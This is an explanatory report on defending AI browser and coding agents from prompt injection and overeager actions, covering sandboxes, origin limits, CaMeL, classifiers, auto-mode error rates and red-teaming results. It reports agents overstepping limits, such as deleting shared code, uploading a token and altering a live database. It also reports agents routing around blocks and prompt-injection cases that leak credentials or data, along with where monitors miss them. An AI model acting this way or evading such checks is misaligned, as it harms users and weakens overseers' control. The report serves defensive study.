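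By March 2026 OpenAI was running Canvas and ChatGPT Apps, which show other companies' services inside ChatGPT, in a sandbox. This is an isolated environment that detects unexpected communications and asks the user for consent. OpenAI's *What is the canvas feature in ChatGPT* adds that ChatGPT asks about third parties OpenAI doesn't know, and that the app may communicate with them once the user agrees. The user can keep features such as maps and exchange rates but occasionally has to answer a question. However, the user approves who receives data, and OpenAI does not mention any limit on what the app may send afterwards.

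Companies can avoid relying on employees to decide which connections to approve. OpenAI turns off network access for Canvas code by default in enterprise workspaces, and administrators can turn it on. With access off, an app that needs outside software or other web resources may never finish loading. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* also removes the user's option to approve these connections, and ChatGPT may not show images from the web in this mode.

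For apps from other companies, developers can do some of this work in advance. In *Verifying URLs used in apps*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reported that users saw a warning every time they followed a link from the app to the company's own website. The developer had not noticed these warnings in the Booking.com and Uber apps. The recommended fix was to declare the company's sites in the app's settings and submit a new version. This seems worth the effort, because one update can spare users many nearly meaningless warnings.

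An app's list of permitted sites does not restrict requests made inside web pages embedded in its interactive panel. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy*, a guide for developers, explains that the panel runs under a strict content security policy, but an embedded page follows its own. OpenAI therefore leaves embedded pages off by default, and a developer who adds a hotel's booking page, for example, has to review that page's connections separately.

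## Limiting the sites, accounts and data an agent can reach

Checks on addresses and images do not cover what an agent types into a page. An agent working in a user's own browser can read an email on one site and fill in a form on another, and the form's owner receives whatever the agent typed. So developers also limit which sites and accounts an agent can use, and where it may send the data it finds there.

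### How browsers keep websites apart

If someone has their bank open in one tab and an unfamiliar website in another, a rule called the same-origin policy prevents code on the unfamiliar site from reading the bank's page. Even the http and https versions of a page count as separate origins because their protocols differ. The policy restricts only code, so the person can still copy their bank balance and paste it anywhere.

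An agent can copy data between sites without the user's knowledge, because what it reads on one site stays in its history and it may later type it into another. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* that the policy is then only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. They tested seven browser agents in early 2026. They demonstrated cross-origin data theft in ChatGPT Atlas and found the conditions for it in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. The agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox had stronger security but could do much less.

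Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, measured how often private data reached the wrong site. When they tested BrowserOS, an open-source browser, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, hand-written attacks caused leaks in 3% to 100% of runs, depending on the pair of sites. Data could also leak without an attack when a page contained a frame, a section that loads content from another site. When the user asked the agent to write a summary of such a page in a text box on that page, the agent copied private data out of the frame in every run. The researchers saw no leaks without an attack when the agent visited the two sites one after the other.

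Their remedy, SOPGuard, labels everything the agent reads with its origin and keeps the label on anything the agent writes from it. The user must approve before the agent enters labelled data on a different origin. In their tests, SOPGuard reduced leaks to zero, made no significant difference to task completion and increased running time by 2.07% to 5.79%.

The usefulness result may be too favourable because the benchmark that Wang and colleagues built has no harmless tasks in which data has to move between sites. Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPIDES* that without such tasks, blocking every transfer doesn't seem to reduce usefulness. SOPGuard also doesn't address leaks within a single site, such as an agent posting a customer's account details from a shop's website in a public comment on that site.

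### Agent Origin Sets in Chrome

Google wanted Chrome's agent to carry data between relevant sites without asking each time. The design Parker described in December 2025 keeps two sets of origins for each task, one read-only and one read-writable. The agent can read pages from both sets, but it can click and type only on read-writable origins. Data from either set can go only to read-writable origins.

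The planning model proposes origins, and a separate gating function decides whether each one is relevant. The gating function receives no web content, so a hostile page cannot influence it directly. The planning model can use pages the user has shared, but it still cannot add an origin on its own. When the agent moves to a new origin, Chrome checks relevance with a variant of the User Alignment Critic, a model that compares actions with the user's goal.

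Chrome can also hide a frame from the model, but not from the user, if the frame comes from an origin outside the sets. This hides most advertisements from the agent, which is useful because an attacker can buy an advertisement on a respectable site. It can also hide frames the agent needs. If a hotel loads its booking calendar from another company and the gating function wrongly rejects that company's origin, the agent will not see which rooms are free.

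Origin sets limit the sites that data can reach, but not what happens on those sites. A permitted site may still contain a review with hostile instructions that the agent reads, or a public comment box where the agent could post private data.

Google first shipped a simpler version that tracks only the read-writable set. Parker says Google did this because it could not find the right balance without seeing how the limits affected real tasks, and that it would adjust them to reduce friction. Parker does not say how this version treats a site the agent only needs to read. A few weeks later, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Chrome with Gemini and found that it still met the conditions for theft between origins, which suggests that the hidden frames were not yet protecting the tested feature.

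The most recent description is *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), an August post from Google for business customers. Chrome now limits the agent to origins strictly relevant to the task, which is meant to keep a compromised agent away from unrelated sites where the user is signed in. The post does not mention a read-only set of origins, so it is unclear whether Google has added one. For companies, Chrome also applies an employee's access limits to the agent, such as a ban on exporting certain data.

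### Site permissions in Claude in Chrome

Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, can let the user decide which sites it uses. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, a user who selects "Manually approve" sees a plan listing the sites Claude would use. Once the user approves the plan, Claude can work on those sites but must ask before using any others. The user probably knows better than a gating function which sites a task needs, but may approve the plan without reading it.

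Users can also allow one action at a time or give Claude continuing permission for a site, which they can later withdraw. Anthropic recommends continuing permission only for sites the user completely trusts, because Claude may take unintended actions anywhere on the site. In the side panel's default mode, Claude screens its own actions and asks less often, so listing sites in advance seems to protect only people who choose the manual mode.

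Some sites are off limits whatever the user prefers. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* says that when Anthropic began testing the extension with 1,000 users in August 2025, it blocked financial services, adult content and pirated content. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Claude now asks for permission before opening a financial site, while adult sites and known pirate sites remain blocked. Anthropic admits that it has probably not found every site in these categories.

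The change lets a user ask Claude whether a refund has reached their bank account, for example, though Anthropic still strongly advises against using Claude to manage financial accounts. In the pilot, Claude asked before making a purchase, but the current guide prohibits purchases altogether. Allowing more sites while prohibiting purchases seems sensible, because reading a balance is often useful and an unwanted payment is hard to reverse. However, access to bank pages also gives an attacker more private data to steal.

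An organisation's administrator can restrict Claude to a list of approved sites or block particular ones. In organisations that have turned on Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American law on health data, the extension is off by default. If an owner turns it on, it cannot open any site until the owner allows specific sites or changes the default policy.

### Browsing signed in and signed out

An agent that browses signed out sees roughly what any stranger would, so a planted instruction cannot make it read the user's past orders or send messages in the user's name. The user loses little if the task is comparing prices or reading reviews, but most other errands suffer greatly because saved addresses, member prices and existing bookings require a login.

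Anthropic recommends giving the agent a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts such as banking, healthcare and government services. The user signs in only to the accounts the agent needs, perhaps a supermarket and an airline. If the user isn't signed in to their bank in that profile, even a manipulated agent cannot open the bank account there. The profile also reduces accidental exposure, because Claude takes screenshots of the tabs it works in and everything visible becomes part of the conversation. The drawback is that the user has to set up the extra profile and switch between profiles. OpenAI's dots start with a similar separation, because each works on its own computer.

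When an agent needs to sign in, a password manager can enter the password without showing it to the model, with almost no loss of usefulness to the user. Chrome's agent asks the user before signing in through Google Password Manager, and the model has no direct access to the stored passwords. Anthropic offers a similar option with 1Password, which fills in the login so that passwords and one-time codes never enter Claude's context.

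Keeping a password from the model does not protect the account. Once the login succeeds, the agent can use the site as the user, and so can an attacker who has misled the agent. Developers also need to keep the completed form from the model, because Roesner and Kohlbrenner found browser agents that could read passwords the page showed only as dots.

### The dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL

Even with all these limits, the model that reads a hostile page may still be the one that chooses the next action. In April 2023 Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern, which divides the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted content. A quarantined model reads that content but has no tools. It stores its answers under labels, and the privileged model can refer to a label without seeing the text behind it.

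*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that Google DeepMind researchers found in this design. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model has to find Bob's address in some meeting notes. If an attacker has altered the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will send the document there even though its own input contained no hostile text.

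DeepMind's system, CaMeL, adds a record of where each piece of data came from:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program, written in a restricted form of the Python language.
2. A separate interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the quarantined model extracts it.
4. The interpreter records the source of every value and who may read it, including values derived from other values.
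5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a security policy. For example, it may send an email automatically to a trusted address but ask the user about an unknown one.

The policy does not depend on a model recognising an attack. The quarantined model can also be small enough to run on the user's own device, which keeps private documents away from the company that runs the larger model. But someone has to write and maintain the policies, and Willison is nervous about any system that expects ordinary users to think about them.

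### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises early results in which limits on an agent's access stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 harmless tasks in office work, messaging, banking and travel, along with attacks that try to disrupt them.

More recent tests show a larger loss. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran teams of agents on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. Adding CaMeL to each agent reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. Most failures occurred because CaMeL sets its plan before seeing any data. Unlike an ordinary agent, a CaMeL agent can't add a step when it finds an unexpected result and can follow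 only the paths already in its program.

Those figures leave out the effect of CaMeL's security policies, which Peters-Gill and colleagues did not switch on. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that enabling them halves CaMeL's task completion on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The paper's own agent, which also controls where data flows, roughly matched the task completion of CaMeL without policies, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. At least part of the loss therefore seems to come from CaMeL's particular design.

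*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports a similar pattern on all of AgentDojo. An adapted version of CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. SecureClaw, which lets the agent choose each step after seeing the previous result, completed 59 of them.

CaMeL's low attack success rate may partly reflect agents stopping early. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined 5,581 attacked runs in which CaMeL blocked the attack but failed the user's task. In 4,706 of them, the agent made at most two tool calls before it stopped, so it had little opportunity to do harm but was also of little use.

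Fixing a plan in advance is harder still when the agent works by looking at a screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for many possible screens, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. Their plans averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for AgentDojo. They report keeping up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, based on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection. The protected version completed 62 of these when it had five attempts at each. On the first attempt it completed 31, or 28%, which is closer to what a user would experience. A deceptive page could still influence which of the prepared branches the agent followed.

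### Labels for the parts of a page

Many web tasks depend on what a page says. *Prismata* (2026) gives the example of ordering the best-reviewed bow from a shop. The agent has to use reviews written by strangers, which appear on the same page as the shop's own prices and buttons. Trusting the whole page exposes the agent to a hostile review, but an agent that trusted none of it would have to ask the user about every consequential click.

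SPIDES, built by Zverev and colleagues, instead labels the separate parts of a page. Users list the sites whose operators they trust, and those operators mark which parts of their pages are trustworthy and who may read each part. The software hides untrusted or confidential parts from the model behind labels, much as the dual-LLM pattern does. The agent can reveal a hidden part, but once it has read untrusted text, such as a review, it needs the user's approval for consequential actions. A SPIDES agent, unlike one using CaMeL, can choose its next step after looking at a page.

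Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES and SOPGuard on 28 artificial websites with 56 harmless tasks, 22 of which required moving data between sites. To test the worst case, they let the attacker choose a model's output whenever the model had read untrusted content. Here SPIDES blocked all 56 attacks, while 53.2% to 73.2% succeeded against SOPGuard. SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the harmless tasks, depending on the model.

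These are the best recent figures for a browser agent with such strict controls, but they assume correct labels on every page. SPIDES treats unlabelled content on a trusted site as trustworthy. If a shop is on the user's list but has not labelled its reviews, a hostile review will reach the model as trusted text. Website owners would have to add the labels, and they have little reason to start until popular browsers use them.

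*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that rearranging how agents communicate can recover only some of the lost usefulness. Recovering the rest depends on declassification, which means deciding when restricted data may be released.

### A grocery order across two sites

Parker mentions a task that shows how these limits differ in practice. A user asks an agent to take the ingredient list for a recipe from a cooking site and add the items to a basket at a supermarket, where the user has an account with a saved address and payment card. The recipe page also has an advertisement and reader comments.

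| Limit | What the agent can do | What the limit breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Approval whenever data moves between sites (SOPGuard) | Read the recipe, and enter the ingredients once the user approves | The user may have to approve each ingredient separately |
| Chrome's full origin sets | Copy the ingredients without asking, if the gating function accepts both sites; it does not see an advertisement from an unrelated origin | The agent cannot try a specialist shop that the gating function considers irrelevant |
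| Claude in Chrome with an approved plan | Use both sites after one approval | Another shop needs a new approval, and the user has to pay |
| Signed-out browsing | Read the recipe and look up public prices | No saved address, member prices or past orders; the user has to sign in to finish |
| CaMeL | Follow a program written before it opens either site | The task may fail if an ingredient is out of stock and the program has no alternative |
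| SPIDES | Copy the ingredients without asking, if the user trusts both sites and the recipe has a trusted, public label | If the cooking site is not on the user's list, using its ingredients at the supermarket needs approval |

SOPGuard interrupts the user most over a harmless transfer, since copying the ingredients is the purpose of the task. Chrome's design and an approved plan in Claude avoid these interruptions by setting permissions for sites instead of individual pieces of data. For a shopper today, approving two sites in a browser profile without a bank login seems a good compromise. The agent can still do almost all of the task, and if manipulated, it could reach only the supermarket account.

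A planted comment under the recipe could still lead the agent to add an expensive bottle of wine to the basket. Limits on sites and logins do not prevent this, because both sites are relevant and the wine involves no private data. CaMeL would hide the comment from its planner, but its quarantined model might still return wine as an ingredient. SPIDES would hide the comment unless the user had listed the cooking site as trusted and the site had failed to label the comment as untrusted. With the other limits, the wine stays in the basket unless a check on the agent's actions catches it or the user notices it before paying.

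## Screening what the agent reads and checking what it does

A developer can try to keep the unwanted bottle of wine out of the shopper's basket by catching the planted comment when the agent reads it, or by stopping the agent when it tries to add the wine. Most of these checks depend on a model's judgement, so they miss some attacks and block some harmless work.

### Training models and marking untrusted text

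Developers first train the model itself to resist attacks. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it said it had used reinforcement learning, placing prompt injections in simulated web pages and rewarding Claude for recognising them and refusing to comply, even when the instructions looked urgent or official. Google also trains Gemini on known attacks, according to Parker.

This safeguard reduces the agent's usefulness very little, because it adds no warnings and blocks no sites. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that training Gemini in this way did not significantly affect its performance on normal tasks. It also said that no model is completely immune and that it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. Training examples can go out of date as attackers change their methods, for example by turning to social engineering.

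Chrome's agent also uses spotlighting, a technique that marks text by its source and tells the model to put the user's instructions ahead of anything on a page. Marking adds little overhead and users never notice it, but labels alone stopped none of the leaks in the Silent Egress experiments.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated published defences based on marking, training and detection by adapting their attacks to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the companies that use these methods know their limits.

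### Classifiers that scan pages

A classifier is a model that labels content or actions as allowed or suspect. Chrome runs one on every page its agent sees. It runs at the same time as the planning model, which should keep the delay short. If it flags a page as a deliberate attempt to misdirect the agent, Chrome stops the agent from acting on that content.

Anthropic scans all untrusted content that Claude takes in while browsing. Its classifiers look for commands in hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons. In Claude Code, a similar scan covers files, web pages and the output of other tools. When something looks suspicious, Claude still receives it, but with a warning to treat it cautiously and return to the user's request.

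False alarms are less disruptive when they only trigger a warning. For example, a classifier may mistake an article about prompt injection for an attack. An agent that receives the article with a warning can still summarise it, whereas an agent barred from acting on it could fail the task. But a warning also protects less when the alarm is correct, because the agent may ignore it.

Scanning tool results takes time, but Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues that the delay is worth accepting. If a hostile result leads an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised request, so nobody is likely to find the problem afterwards. A small, fast model can do the scanning. Anthropic wants results from tools the user trusts to be scanned in the same way, because a GitHub connection that has passed every malware check can still deliver a document written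 by a stranger.

OpenAI is more sceptical, saying that systems that sort incoming text into attacks and ordinary content do not usually catch fully developed attacks. If a hotel's page says that bookings have moved to another company's site, a filter that reads only that page cannot determine whether this is true.

The companies disagree less than this suggests. OpenAI objects to relying only on input filters, and Parker concedes that Chrome's classifier cannot flag everything that might influence the model. Google, writing about its Workspace office products, says prompt injection cannot be solved once and then left alone. A filter seems worth having for cruder attacks, as long as the developer limits what the agent can do as strictly as they would without one.

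*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) supports placing more emphasis on checking a model's output. It describes an automated attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attacks on nine sets of defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held used ordinary application code to check each response before the user received it, and it allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

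However, that task was unusually easy to check, because the attacker was after secrets embedded in the system and a program can search a response for a known secret. A program can't check a shopping basket this way for items the user didn't want, because it has no list of them.

### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

Chrome's planning model reads web pages and proposes each action. Google added a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which compares each proposal with the user's goal and approves or vetoes it. Both models are built with Gemini. After a veto, the Critic sends feedback and the planning model tries again. If the planning model keeps failing, it can return control to the user.

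The Critic receives only metadata about the proposed action and no unfiltered web content, so text on a hostile page cannot reach it directly. Google took this idea partly from the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL. Chrome's planner, unlike CaMeL's, can change its plan after reading a page, but whether an action is allowed depends on a model's output instead of a fixed policy.

Parker acknowledges that the Critic has less context, but says it also has a simpler job. The missing context matters most when an action looks right but the details are wrong. On the Lisbon trip, the agent might propose reserving a hotel room, as the user requested. The Critic would not read the line on the page saying that the rate is non-refundable, and it could not tell that the agent had chosen the hotel because of a planted review.

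Whether the Critic would stop the agent from adding the bottle of wine depends on how Chrome describes the action. "Add item to basket" fits a grocery order, so the Critic would have no reason to block it. A description that named the wine would give the Critic more information, but without the recipe it still couldn't tell whether the dish needed wine.

Missing context can also cause false alarms. A hotel's page may explain that customers pay on another company's site. A model that is given only the user's request and the proposed action doesn't have that explanation, so it may flag the payment step as unrelated to the task.

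Parker does not say exactly what the metadata contains. If it includes text written by the planning model, a page that has misled the planner might influence the Critic indirectly. Parker also gives no error rates, so readers cannot tell how often the Critic wrongly approves or rejects an action. In August 2026 Berschadski still described the Critic as analysing only metadata, so Google seems satisfied with the trade-off.

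### How auto mode sorts actions

Anthropic has published far more about a comparable check, Claude Code's auto mode. Auto mode began in March 2026 as a tool for programmers, and in October Anthropic announced plans to extend it to most Claude apps. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents it as a middle option for long tasks, between approving every command by hand and turning off all permission checks.

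Anthropic explained the design in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company keeps a log of incidents in which its own agents did damage or nearly did. One agent misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a live database. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour, because the agents were trying to help but went beyond what the user wanted.

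An agent may also do harm because of an honest mistake, a prompt injection or a goal of its own, though Anthropic said it did not currently see agents pursuing their own goals in practice. Blocking a dangerous action helps whatever the cause, but Anthropic tuned auto mode mainly for overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, of which it had real examples.

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

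1. **Actions that change nothing.** Reading and searching files need no check. Actions that match a narrow rule set by the user also run at once. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the check.
2. **Edits to files inside the project.** These also run without a check, since programmers can review them through version control, which records every change.
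3. **Everything else.** A classifier examines typed commands, web requests, the use of outside tools, changes to files elsewhere and the starting of helper agents.

Most programming consists of reading and editing files, so the first two tiers keep routine work fast. The classifier checks the remaining actions in two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs a single token, yes or no, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the same model examines the same input again, reasoning step by step. Only the final instruction differs between the stages, so the system can reuse most of the computation from the first.

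The classifier has more than twenty rules for what to block, covering destroying or leaking data, weakening security, acting on things there is no reason to trust, and skipping reviews or interfering with other people's work. A few exceptions allow harmless actions the rules would otherwise block, such as installing software the project already lists. By default, the classifier treats only the project's own code repository as trusted. A company can add its own servers and services to the trusted list, which should reduce false alarms.

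Under its instructions, the classifier must consider what an action would do. If the agent writes a program and then runs it, the classifier has to examine the program as well as the command that starts it. It must also check whether the user authorised the action itself; it is not enough for the action to be related to the user's goal. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code) does not authorise the agent to delete a batch of them from a shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

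### What the classifier does not receive

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes everything the agent writes about its actions, because the agent could persuade the classifier to allow something it should block, for example by claiming that the user had already approved a deletion.

Anthropic also removes the results of tool calls from the classifier's input, since hostile instructions usually enter through them. If a web page causes an agent to send passwords to an outside server, the classifier can recognise the danger without reading the page, because sending them conflicts with what the user wants, whatever the reason.

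This makes it harder to tell where a detail came from. If a user asks an agent to cancel a computing job without naming it, and the agent then tries to cancel a particular job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job's name in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepted this loss in return for better resistance to prompt injection.

The classifier did worse on overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results, perhaps because the longer record gave the agent's account more influence over the decision. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions the user had clearly requested. The user's messages therefore serve mainly to keep the agent useful.

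Helper agents need extra checks because they receive instructions from the main agent as though they came from a user, so a task nobody requested could look fully authorised. The classifier reviews the task when the main agent hands it over, then reviews the helper's actions when it finishes, in case something the helper read has misled it. If the actions look suspicious, the main agent receives the results with a warning attached.

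Basing decisions on the user's messages can also fail, because an attacker can trick the user into supplying a malicious instruction. In an internal exercise in February 2026, before auto mode launched, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that contained a hidden request for cloud credentials. Claude sent the credentials out in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that a classifier has nothing unusual to detect when the instruction comes from the user. Only limits on the agent's environment would have worked, such as blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials where the agent could not read them.

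### The published error rates

Anthropic measured the classifier's false positive rate, which is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and its false negative rate, which is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. Both rates are per action, not per task.

| | False positive rate on 10,000 real actions | False negative rate on 52 real overeager actions | False negative rate on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
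|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast filter and second review | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 10,000 real actions came from Anthropic employees' ordinary use of Claude Code. If all of them were harmless, the fast filter would flag about 850, and the second review would release about 810 of these, leaving 40 blocked. An agent making 200 such tool calls in a session would face about 17 false blocks with the fast filter alone, and on average fewer than one with both stages.

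The second review also lets some dangerous actions through. Misses rose from about 18 to 57 in 1,000 for the synthetic leaks, and from three or four to about nine in 52 for the overeager actions. Anthropic gave up some protection to make the product tolerable, which seems reasonable, since people who faced 17 pointless interruptions per session would probably turn it off.

The 17% miss rate is the figure most relevant to everyday risk, but also the least certain. The classifier missed nine of the 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, because Anthropic collected it from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The classifier might do better or worse on the unnoticed actions.

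The sample of synthetic leaks is larger, so its interval is narrower, about 4% to 7%. That range applies only to leaks that Anthropic generated for the test, many of them deliberately disguised.

How often a block is correct depends on how common dangerous actions are, as well as on these rates. If ten actions in every 10,000 were dangerous, the classifier would stop about eight of them and also block 40 harmless actions. Five out of six blocks would be false alarms, even with a false positive rate of 0.4%.

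In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a user might have asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change without saying that it could overwrite the change's shared history. In other cases, the classifier treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. Anthropic tried rewriting the instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

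Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement for people who would otherwise switch off permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who carefully review every action. In a later study, it found that auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than paid human testers did.

### Ambiguous requests and unchecked edits

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on requests that make consent hard to judge. They wrote 128 prompts asking an agent to delete old code branches or stored files, cancel computing jobs, or restart services. In each case, the user's own items were next to similar ones the agent was supposed to leave alone. Some prompts named a single item, and others asked vaguely for help with anything stale.

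The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of the 142 unsafe ones, 115 went ahead, a false negative rate of 81.0%. Ji and colleagues say this figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they chose borderline cases, whereas Anthropic's sample came from real work.

Auto mode does not check edits inside a project, which was part of the problem. When the agent could not find the command it expected, it often edited a project file that recorded the jobs or stored items, which in this test had the same effect as running the command. As a result, the classifier never examined 93 of the 253 actions, and 51 of those 93 were unsafe.

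The classifier also made many errors on the actions it did examine, letting through 64 of 91 unsafe ones (70.3%) and blocking 22 of 69 safe ones (31.9%). When the prompts concerned live systems instead of test systems, it caught more unsafe actions but also blocked many more legitimate ones. Overall, the share of tasks that the agent completed safely rose only from 29.7% without auto mode to 32.8% with it.

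The tasks were artificial, since few real projects would let an agent cancel a colleague's job by editing a text file. A model judged whether each action was safe, though a person who reviewed 50 of its judgements agreed with 44. Still, the results for actions the classifier examined support Anthropic's own diagnosis that it is better at recognising danger than at deciding what a vague request permits. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, the classifier now checks changes to certain protected files, but other edits inside the project are still exempt.

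OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks network access by default. A separate agent reviews only requests to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from internal use. The sandbox handled 9,280 without review. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused seven.

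An unreviewed action in Codex can still damage the project, but it should not be able to send data out, because the sandbox blocks the connection. That is a better reason to skip a review than assuming edits are harmless. The drawback is that routine network requests need approval, which is why OpenAI wanted an automatic reviewer.

In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. This does not show that it is better than Anthropic's classifier, because the two companies used different test cases. More powerful models were better at noticing risks and understanding what the user wanted, so a developer who chooses a small model to save time and money may get more errors. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that people and automated attackers misled the reviewer in some tests, and that it should not be treated as a guarantee.

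### The Apollo Research test

Anthropic also asked Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to look for weaknesses in auto mode. In the first campaign, a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to see whether the classifier would block them. The attacks covered general failures, data exfiltration and threats to safety. According to Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), the company also used existing collections of test cases for monitoring systems.

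Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks along with its recommendations. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo tested the new version on other attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. This matters because a developer can easily block the attacks it has been shown without improving anything else.

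According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the new version caught about half of the attacks in that second set that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. If the old version had missed 12 attacks in 100, the new one would miss about eight. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%.

The 7% rate does not describe ordinary use, where the rate could be higher or lower. Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's failures, and Anthropic says they were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. But an overeager action can look like sensible problem-solving, and in Anthropic's March figures the classifier missed a larger share of real overeager actions than of synthetic leaks. The Apollo test does show that the changes helped against unfamiliar attacks. Anthropic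 does not report how the changes affected the false positive rate, so their effect on usefulness is unknown.

Apollo raises a question that every developer of such a check faces: how much information should it get? A classifier with too little can't judge an action properly, but adding too much makes it slower and more expensive and brings back the danger of prompt injection. Anthropic has Claude Code collect some facts itself, so the classifier gets context without relying on the agent's account. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the answer to the classifier.

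Apollo also asks when a check should block a risky change. Blocking it as soon as the agent writes it may stop work that would never have caused harm. Waiting until the agent runs or publishes the change avoids this, but leaves fewer chances to catch a harmful one.

Auto mode's current rules also block actions in Claude in Chrome that could send page content, cookies or login details to another origin, but they allow Claude to open an address the user has named. Another rule stops Claude from posting a link to a public sharing service if the address contains the shared content and the user has not named that service. The rule covers the same kind of leak as OpenAI's index check, but it relies on a classifier's judgement, whereas OpenAI compares addresses exactly.

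### What happens after a refusal

When auto mode blocks an action, the task continues. Claude receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to decide.

This makes false positives tolerable. With a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 200 checked actions has about a 55% chance of at least one false block, if the errors are independent. If each block ended the session, more than half of these sessions would fail unnecessarily. Anthropic says that a false positive instead leads to a single retry, and that Claude usually finds another route. Codex works similarly. Of the seven refusals in OpenAI's illustration, four led to a safer alternative and three required the user's attention.

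Some harmless actions have no alternative, so the user needs a way to overrule the classifier. Claude Code lists recently blocked actions, and the user can approve one for another attempt. The user can also give permission in a message, but it has to be specific. For example, "You can force-push" does not permit the agent to overwrite a branch's shared history unless the user names the branch. Anthropic removed this option for data exfiltration, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This is inconvenient when the classifier has mistaken a legitimate transfer for a leak.

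When a program runs Claude Code unattended, there may be nobody to decide whether a blocked action should go ahead. In March, such a run ended once it reached the limit on refusals. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude now keeps working, although the blocked action still does not run. A nightly job can therefore finish the parts that were not blocked, but an agent that has gone wrong gets more attempts to find something the classifier will allow.

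Even with a user present, an agent that is blocked from doing something may try another way that is no safer. Suppose a classifier stops an agent from emailing the user's passport details to an unfamiliar hotel address. The agent might then enter them in a form on the hotel's website, which could be the proper way to complete the booking or could leak the same details. The limit on repeated refusals does not help if the second attempt succeeds, so the form submission needs its own check.

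## Deciding when to ask the user

An automatic check may block an email containing a passport scan because the hotel's address is unfamiliar. Only the user knows that the hotel's manager phoned that morning to ask for the scan. Asking the user to confirm the email lets the agent use that knowledge, but it interrupts the user, and frequent requests cause approval fatigue. Developers therefore have to choose which actions need confirmation and what each request should show.

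### The moments at which products ask

OpenAI and Parker describe the confirmations in ChatGPT and Chrome. *Magentic-UI* (2025) presents a research system from Microsoft and reproduces the instructions for the model that decides when to ask the user. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) records when the earlier browser agents OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use stopped to consult the user.

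| Moment | Product | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wants to open an unverified link | ChatGPT | Copy the link, open it or leave it |
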